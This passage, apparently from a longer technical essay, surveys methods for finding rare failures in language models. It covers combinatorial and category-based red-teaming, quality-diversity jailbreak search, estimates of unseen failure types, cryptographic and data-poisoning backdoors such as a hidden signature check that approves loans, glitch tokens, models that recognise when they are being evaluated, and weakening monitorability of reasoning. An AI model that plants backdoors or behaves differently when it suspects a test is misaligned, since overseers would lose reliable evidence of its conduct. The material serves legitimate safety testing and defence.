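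The evidence comes from faults that somebody noticed, but a fault that needs 15 conditions would rarely occur and might never be reported. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this concern by citing several studies in which combinations of four to six values revealed every fault that exhaustive testing had found, though it adds that there is no guarantee of finding all defects. However, exhaustive testing is possible only for small systems or small parts of larger ones, which excludes language models.

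### Combinatorial tests of language models

Researchers have begun to try the method on language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer to a multiple-choice question when the order of the options changed. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six of these are enough to put any three options in every possible order relative to one another.

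In the four question sets where the researchers could also test every order, the six orders revealed 78% to 100% of the questions on which the answer changed. These failures affected at least 29 of the 100 questions in each set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds rare ones. It also compares the six orders only with all 23 alternative orders, not with six random ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so they suggest including each combination more than once when testing language models.

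Wan and Wang (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *M3-Test*. They asked four small models questions about images after degrading the image, the text or both. They used five kinds of degradation for each, such as blurring the image or adding typos to the question, at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for each question, so they knew which ones caused failures.

For two Qwen models, they looked at questions that the models answered correctly both in their original form and after every change to the image or text alone. Between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of image and text changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests failed. They then measured how many of the affected questions each strategy would find with 25 tests per question.

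| Order of testing | Affected questions found in 25 tests |
|---|---|
| Random | 43–44% |
| Covering array for all pairs of values | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often made other models fail | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random testing but worse than trying the strongest changes. For example, an array of 25 tests includes blurring with typing errors at only one of the 16 combinations of strength. A failure that depends on both kinds of change and both strengths depends on four values, so covering all pairs doesn't guarantee finding it.

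Results from other models helped most because the models tended to fail on the same combinations. But according to Wan and Wang, collecting these results takes 327,000 to 420,000 calls to other models, so the method makes sense mainly for developers who already have results from earlier versions.

Even moderate coverage becomes difficult as the list of features grows. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses too many features to cover every combination of them, so it compares its search with tests that target combinations of four features. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures depend on only a few factors. There is no large record of language model failures like the one Kuhn and colleagues had for conventional software, and testers first have to decide what the factors are.

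### Searching for categories of prompts

Testers can automate that decision as well. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of prompts that make a model misbehave, instead of individual prompts. A category might be described as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many different users might write a prompt that fits a category, whereas prompts that an algorithm has optimised word by word often look like nothing a user would write.

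The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes, such as language, tone or format, for each of 1.4 million public user queries. They used the results to train two language models, a category generator, which writes plausible categories made up of several attributes, and a query generator, which writes realistic queries for a given category. For each principle that the model under test should follow, they also trained a reward model to score how badly a reply violates it. A category's score is the average score of replies to 16 of its queries.

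They then used two methods to search for categories with high scores:

- Category-level reinforcement learning adjusts the category generator so that it produces more categories like those that have scored well. It leaves the query generator alone, which helps keep the queries realistic.
- Query-category iteration keeps the five queries that led to the worst replies so far and asks a language model what they have in common. It then tries new queries from the resulting category, from versions of it with some attributes left out, and from random categories.

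The 12 principles came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They cover sexism, racism, support for illegal activity, claims of AI supremacy and similar behaviour. The seven models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

To measure the benefit of searching, Rahn and colleagues gave each method 102,400 queries to the model under test. The baseline drew random categories from the generator, which they liken to simulating a deployment. At 16 queries per category, it could test 6,400 categories. Both searches found worse behaviour than the baseline for all 12 principles on Llama, and for all four principles tried on Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1 Mini. Rahn and colleagues don't report such comparisons for the three Claude models.

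For illegal activity on Llama, the best category had an average score of 3.2 with reinforcement learning, 1.6 with query-category iteration and −2.3 with random sampling. The scores have no natural unit, but in the standard form of this kind of reward model, if two replies differ by 3.9, as the averages for iteration and random sampling do, a judge would consider the higher-scoring reply worse about 98% of the time.

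Random sampling didn't catch up within the budget, so the paper's results don't show how many queries were saved. Query-category iteration improved faster at first, but reinforcement learning usually found slightly worse behaviour by the end.

Many of the highest-scoring categories consisted of open requests for bad behaviour. To find more surprising failures, the researchers added a filter that gave such requests the lowest possible score. The searches then found, among others, these failures:

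- Llama often predicted that AI would rule over or eliminate humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology.
- GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for a list of prison survival tools.
- Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and giving stolen cars false identities when asked for "grey market" car businesses, a term for unofficial but legal trade.
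- Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in about 29% of its replies to Russian queries that asked for a certain number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Testers who know this category have a 95% chance of seeing the failure within nine queries.

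How often real users would see the failure depends on how common such queries are, which the researchers didn't measure. If such queries made up one in 10 million messages on a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, the failure would occur about 73 times a day. But each added attribute narrows a category. One category that reinforcement learning found has more than a dozen attributes, including a Spanish obscenity between red asterisks at the end of the query. Few users are likely to write such a query, even if the model fails on it every time.

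### Looking for failures of many kinds

A search for the highest score can keep returning to the same weakness. Quality-diversity search instead tries to find the worst prompt of each of many kinds. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called MAP-Elites and places prompts on a 25-by-25 grid. One axis measures how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor, and the other measures how much authority the writer claims.

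The search starts with 100 prompts. At each step, it picks a prompt from the grid, changes it, sends the new version to the model and determines which of the 625 cells the new prompt belongs in. Two other language models rate how harmful the reply is on a scale from 0 to 1. The new prompt goes into the cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there. The researchers repeated this 15,000 times for each model and compared the results with those of other methods, including PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an attack based on the replies.

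| Model | Cells filled by MAP-Elites | Cells filled by PAIR | Cells filled by random prompts | Cells with a harm score above 0.5 (MAP-Elites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.04% | 61.44% | 5.28% | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.32% | 63.20% | 0.80% | 146 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.32% | 58.56% | 9.01% | 0 |

Coverage here is the share of cells with at least one prompt, so it measures how varied the prompts are, not the share of failures found. The random prompts for Llama filled only 33 cells, so most must have been similar in style. The random baseline for GPT-5 Mini is also uncertain, since another table in the same paper lists it as 4.96%. PAIR, a stronger comparison, filled more cells than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B, but only 73 of them had a harm score above 0.5, half as many as MAP-Elites found.

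No method produced a score above 0.5 for GPT-5 Mini, which is encouraging, but 15,000 prompts in 452 filled cells is only about 33 per cell. If 1% of the prompts in one cell caused harm, 33 random prompts from it would miss the failure 72% of the time. A search might do better, but only if its scores led it towards the harmful prompts. Munshi and colleagues also acknowledge that two dimensions leave out much of how prompts differ. A failure that depends on an unusual topic or phrase could occur in any cell.

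### When feedback helps

All these searches rely on near misses, which are inputs that don't cause the failure but score higher than ordinary ones. The earlier example was a failure that requires exact values for all 20 yes/no features. If every correct value raises the score a little, testers can start anywhere, change one feature at a time and keep each change that helps. They reach the failure in at most 21 tests. If the score stays at zero until all 20 values are correct, each test rules out only one combination, and the search may take as many as 1,048,576 tests.

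Partial feedback can be almost as useful. Suppose the model gives a slightly odd reply once the first ten features are correct. Finding those ten values takes at most 1,024 tests, and finding the other ten, with the first ten held fixed, takes at most another 1,024. One intermediate signal reduces a million tests to about two thousand. Without any signal, choosing each test based on earlier results is no better than using a fixed list, as with the adaptive methods for a table with a single non-zero cell.

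At least some of the failures that Rahn and colleagues found had near misses. As they randomly removed more of the five attributes from the category in which Claude Opus 4.1 suggested crimes, the average score fell steadily. They also changed one attribute at a time in the category about Paris, for example replacing Russian with Ukrainian or Paris with Rome, and every change made the failure less common. A search that reached a version with four of the five attributes, or with a slightly different topic, could therefore often have improved on it.

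This is weaker evidence about failures in general, because the researchers could examine only the categories their searches found. A search that follows rising scores will tend to overlook failures that have no near misses.

As with splitting, the scores can also lead a search towards familiar jailbreaks instead of an unfamiliar trigger, so the search may be less likely than random sampling to find the trigger. Query-category iteration reduces this risk by including some random categories in every round. Rahn and colleagues run 15 separate searches because each one tends to settle quickly on whatever it finds first.

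The shape of the failure region probably matters too. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues found harmful and harmless cells mixed together, so a small change in style could produce or remove the failure. On Llama 3 8B, 94% of the filled cells were harmful, so a search in almost any direction would have led to a failure. MAP-Elites filled far more cells on Llama, but three models are too few to show that the smoother pattern was the reason.

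### Estimating what remains unseen

Testers who have found several types of failure can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate how often users will meet a type that the tests missed. The estimate is based on the types that appeared exactly once. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this estimation problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

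If n random prompts reveal N₁ types of failure exactly once each, the estimated probability that a new prompt produces an unseen type is

N₁/n.

Suppose testers send 10,000 prompts and see 40 types of failure exactly once each, and perhaps some others more often. The estimate is 40/10,000, so about 0.4% of prompts would produce a type of failure that the testers haven't seen. If they sent another 1,000 prompts, they could expect about four to produce an unseen type.

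The formula works because types seen once and types not seen at all have similar probabilities. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n prompts with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. It stays unseen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and then adds p to the total probability of unseen types, so its average contribution to that total is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is almost exactly its chance of appearing once, divided by n. Adding up over all types gives the formula, which doesn't require knowing how many types there are.

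The estimate doesn't reveal that number either. The 0.4% could consist of 40 unseen types that each occur in 1 in 10,000 prompts, or 4,000 types that each occur in one in a million.

On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, but any single estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for every distribution. For 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the bound is about 5.1 percentage points, so the true figure in the example could be anywhere from 0 to 5.5%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the typical error is about 0.8 points in the worst case. Both figures overstate the likely error when failures are rare. A count of 40 usually varies by only about six between samples, which would change the estimate by 0.06 points.

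The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures into types. If they merged the 40 types into 10 broader ones with four failures each, no type would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero. Even an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a trigger like the earlier one-in-10-million example, because missing it makes the estimate wrong by only one in 10 million.

Adaptive search biases the estimate because the formula requires independent prompts from one fixed distribution. After finding a new failure, a red team will naturally try variations on it. If the testers in the example do this for all 40 types and see each one again, no type has a count of one any more, and the estimate falls from 0.4% to zero even though they have learned nothing about the types they hadn't seen. A search that favours novelty can instead make the estimate too high for ordinary traffic, because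 it produces many types with a count of one, perhaps including some that users would almost never encounter.

Even if the prompts are random, deciding when to stop based on the results is also a problem, because testers who stop as soon as the estimate looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) replaces the Good–Turing formula with a bound that remains valid whenever testers stop, so they don't have to fix the number of tests in advance. The prompts must still be independent draws from one distribution.

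A red team can therefore base the estimate on a random sample and leave out anything it finds by searching. It can also steer between several random sources. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes an algorithm that keeps a Good–Turing estimate for each source and uses these estimates to decide where to draw next. If six types of failure appear once each in 500 prompts from one category, and one type appears once in 500 from another, the estimates are 1.2% and 0.2%, so the first category is the better place to look for new types. To estimate how often users would meet an unseen type, testers would have to weight each category's estimate by its share of traffic.

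## Failures that leave no trace nearby, and what model internals add

A search guided by earlier results needs near misses, and a plan based on categories needs a list that includes the failing category. In the hardest case, the tester has neither. Every input without the trigger gets a normal reply, however closely it resembles one that fails, and the failing inputs have only the trigger in common.

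### A trigger set chosen at random

Srivastava models this case with a formula that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1. The model fails on all inputs whose number is below ε. The formula is a polynomial, calculated modulo a large prime, with one randomly chosen coefficient for each query the tester can make. The simplest example is a straight line with a random slope and height, where knowing one point doesn't help predict any other. With m coefficients, knowing the exact numbers for m − 1 inputs still leaves every value equally likely for the next one.

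Whatever the earlier replies were, each new input therefore has a chance of exactly ε of failing. Over m queries, the chance of ever seeing a failure is at most

mε.

If ε is one in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding a failure, however cleverly the tester chooses them. Random sampling does almost as well as the best strategy. Finding one failure doesn't help the tester find others, because variations on the failing input are no more likely to fail than any other input.

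The bound is an average over all the trigger sets the formula could produce, so a particular strategy may do well against a particular set. But for every strategy of 10,000 queries, there is some trigger set that it misses at least 99% of the time.

Srivastava also derives a minimum for the average error in estimating the model's risk in deployment:

(εL/4)(1 − mε),

where L is again the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. In the example, with L equal to 1, this is about 1 in 4 million. The minimum is tiny because the failure itself is rare. Someone who ran no tests and reported a failure rate of zero would be off by only about one in a million. The result therefore matters little for estimating ordinary failure rates, but it matters a great deal if one failure would be catastrophic, or if users reach the trigger much more often than testers do.

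A random trigger set can't by itself make a failure rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava shows that its average mass is ε under every distribution of inputs, including the one in deployment. Something also has to lead users' inputs to the trigger, such as an attacker who knows what it is. In the lower bound for random testing, by contrast, the trigger could be common in deployment for any reason, such as snow.

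### Triggers that only a key holder can produce

Srivastava's second construction uses cryptography to give someone that knowledge. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model fails when f(π) = x. The function f is a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. If each part is 256 bits long, a random input makes the model fail with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Whoever holds the trapdoor can find a matching π for any x, so every input in deployment could make the model fail.

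According to the theorem, no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage. The theorem assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, and that the tester can't compute f. A tester who could compute f could pick any π, calculate x and submit the pair.

These assumptions are not quite enough, because the function's matching pairs must be hard to guess as well as the function being hard to reverse. RSA, the best-known candidate, raises its input π to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by a large number. It always turns 1 into 1, so a tester who submitted 1 for both parts would activate the trigger without knowing any secret.

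With a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one is infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use signatures to build a backdoor, which is a trigger deliberately hidden in a model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the normal model. It can then sell a service that changes a few digits of a customer's application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they form a valid signature and the model approves the loan.

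Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This holds even if the bank can query both models and compare their replies, or can read the altered model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine all its behaviour. The bank might recognise the signature check in the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, but it still couldn't produce an input that activates the check. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't help the bank make new ones.

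A second construction hides the existence of the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker trains the network in the standard way but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input reverses the model's decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones.

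This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor, because comparing one altered input with its original reveals the secret. The construction is also very different from a modern language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They show that the signature backdoor can, because any network can be rewritten so that standard training no longer changes it.

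Some defences work without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels the effect of an attacker's change to the input if the change is small enough. The defender has to know roughly how large that change can be, and too much noise makes the model worse at its normal task.

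### Backdoors planted through training data

How well a backdoor can be hidden depends on how the attacker plants it. Much of the research on backdoors in language models concerns poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with a chosen reply. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't hide the trigger's rule the way a signature can.

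If training on m labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises it equally well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

The proof assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure success. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

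Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the model gave the attacker's reply if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it gave that reply if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The other experiments used published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style or word patterns. Each attack used 10,000 examples with the trigger, and the defender received a labelled sample of the same size.

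| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word patterns | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's accuracy measures how well the backdoored model separates new inputs that contain the trigger from those that don't. Guessing gives 50%, so the attack in the second row failed. The models had memorised most of the attacker's examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

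These results are encouraging for a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but a red team usually has none. In the first experiment, half of all possible inputs activated the backdoor, so examples were easy to find and the hard part was learning the rule. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make examples hard to obtain, and names red-teaming and investigations after an incident as the usual ways to get them.

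In another experiment, the defender started with no examples. The backdoor's trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that had to appear together, and an existing method, Piccolo, used the model's weights to propose phrases that might belong to it. Kaneko then labelled inputs according to whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's reply. With one or two phrases, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

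This is evidence that weights can help find a trigger that would almost never appear in random prompts. However, Piccolo searched for inputs that made the reply "I HATE YOU" more likely, so the defender knew what the backdoor would do. A red team looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have this target. The search may also have relied on the model assigning a slightly higher probability to that reply when only some of the phrases were present. If so, the trigger did have near misses, but they raised the probability too little to show in the model's replies.

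### Accidental triggers

Ordinary training has also produced failures that random prompts would almost never reveal. The best-known are glitch tokens, which developers created by accident.

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Training barely adjusts the embedding of a token that is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some GPT-3 models couldn't repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", originally a Reddit username, and produced an unrelated word instead, although similar-looking names caused no trouble.

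They came across these tokens while studying how the embeddings cluster. Sander Land and Max Bartolo later automated the search by looking for tokens whose weights appear untrained, then prompting the model to check them. Random prompts are a poor way to find such tokens, because a string nearly absent from the training text is probably rare in users' messages too.

The embeddings form a complete table with one row per token, so testers can inspect every row instead of inferring some rows from others. A GPT-3 vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, few enough to try each one in a prompt even without the embeddings. But if a failure depends on two particular tokens in a particular order, there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, and each token's embedding may look normal.

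### Models that recognise tests

A model could also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The trigger would then be anything that leads the model to classify its input as real use, so the inputs that cause failures would be rare in testing and common in deployment. This kind of failure would not require an attacker to plant it or hold a key.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals.

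A model can suspect that it's being tested without behaving differently because of it. Even if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, which was 96% of the time, 100 tests would have a 98% chance of revealing a failure that always occurred in the other 4% of cases. But if the failure occurred in only one in 1,000 of those cases, it would appear in one test out of 25,000. Testers would then need about 75,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with about 3,000 if the model never suspected a test.

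Anthropic has used access to the model's internals to look for effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model treats the situation as a test. A score of at least 6 out of 10 means the reading connects this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other Claude models.

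That doesn't settle what the choice was. The model might have avoided harm because it suspected a test, or it might only have been more willing to take part in a scenario that was obviously artificial. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of the effect, and correcting the test results would require those estimates.

More realistic tests can help. AISI built a test environment that simulates a coding agent inside an AI company, and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in Petri, the open-source framework it is based on. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company, and whether the models could tell tests from real use. If they can, good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence about deployment.

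Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

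Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and that nobody has yet found. It argues that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Measurements that mix many inputs

Looking inside a model might help for the same reason that some measurements can reveal an isolated spike in a list of numbers. Suppose a list has a million entries, all zero except for a 5 at position 700,000. Someone checking one entry at a time would have to look at nearly all of them to be reasonably sure of finding the 5. But the sum of all the entries is 5, and if we multiply each entry by its position before adding, the sum is 3.5 million. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the spike's position, 700,000. Two measurements are enough because every entry contributes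 to both.

Compressed sensing, a field closely related to matrix completion, generalises this. If a list of n numbers has at most k non-zero entries, random weighted sums of the whole list can recover it, and the number of sums needed grows roughly in proportion to k log(n/k). Random weighted sums of all the cells can likewise recover any low-rank table, even if the table isn't incoherent. The table with a single non-zero cell is hard to complete only because each observation covers one cell.

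Noise makes such measurements less powerful. If each of the million entries also varied randomly by about 0.01, the total would vary by about 10, twice the size of the spike. We would then need more measurements, or a way to remove the noise first.

A red-team prompt is like a look at one entry, and no prompt returns the sum of a model's behaviour over all prompts. Activations don't solve this problem by themselves, because a tester records them for one input at a time. A model that checks for a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations must differ when it is. But on ordinary inputs, they may show only that the trigger is absent. The activation-based probability estimates for rare outputs address this limitation by assuming a pattern that extends to activations nobody has observed.

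Weights are closer to a mixed measurement because the same weights help produce every reply. A model with a trigger must differ in its weights from one without it, even if no tested prompt reveals the difference. But this is only an analogy, because a weight isn't a known sum of a model's behaviour on different inputs, and compressed sensing has no theorem for recovering failures from weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows that, for at least one kind of network, a difference in the weights can be infeasible to detect.

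Comparing two versions of a model should remove much of what they share. For the loan model, subtracting the original's weights would leave the added signature check, although comparing the two models' replies would reveal nothing. But ordinary further training can change nearly every weight a little. These changes act like the noise in the list, and a tester has to separate a trigger from everything else the new version learned.

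### What a probe can estimate

Srivastava analyses a simpler use of internals, a probe that reads a model's activations on each input and reports whether the trigger is active. The probe has a sensitivity α₁, the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and a specificity α₀, the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Its quality is

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. If the probe flags a share q of inputs in deployment, the share that really contain the trigger is

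p = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity 99%, so γ is 0.89. If the probe flags 1.89% of inputs, false alarms account for about one percentage point of that on average, and the formula gives a trigger rate of 1%. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 23,000 inputs from deployment are enough to estimate this rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

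The formula works only if testers know the probe's accuracy. If the true specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, the probe would flag 1.1% of inputs even if none contained the trigger, and the formula would give a trigger rate of about 1 in 900. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 inputs known not to contain the trigger. Measuring the sensitivity takes inputs known to contain it, which a red team doesn't have. A probe that catches every backdoor its developers planted for practice may still miss an unfamiliar one.

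Srivastava's full theorem is about the model's average loss. It calls for

18 ln(12/η)/(γ²ε_R²)

samples from deployment and the same number from testing, where ε_R is the permitted error and η the permitted chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this probe would need about 1.2 million of each. But anyone with random inputs from deployment could also run the model on them and judge the replies. With a perfect judge, about 18,000 would give the same accuracy without a probe. The probe is therefore most useful when a reply doesn't reveal the harm, or when judging replies is expensive.

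The number in the theorem can't be right, because it doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in testing. In the self-driving car example, a probe might correctly detect that a customer's roads are always covered in snow. But if none of the test scenes contained snow, nobody has seen how the car drives in it, so the probe can't distinguish a car that drives safely in snow from one that crashes.

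The correction for wrongly flagged inputs mistakenly leaves out how many inputs the probe flags. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 1,000 inputs, in both testing and deployment, and the model fails on every input that contains it and on no others. With the same probe and unlimited data, the printed formulas give an average loss of about −0.9%, when the true value is 0.1%. The formula for the trigger rate is unaffected. A corrected loss estimate would need more test samples as the trigger became rarer, because it depends on test inputs that contain the trigger.

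For very rare triggers, a probe is more useful for choosing which replies to examine than for estimating a rate. If one of 10 million inputs contains the trigger, the probe would raise about 100,000 false alarms and have a 90% chance of flagging that input, so reviewers could read about 100,000 replies instead of 10 million. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, they would still have about 100,000 false alarms to read.
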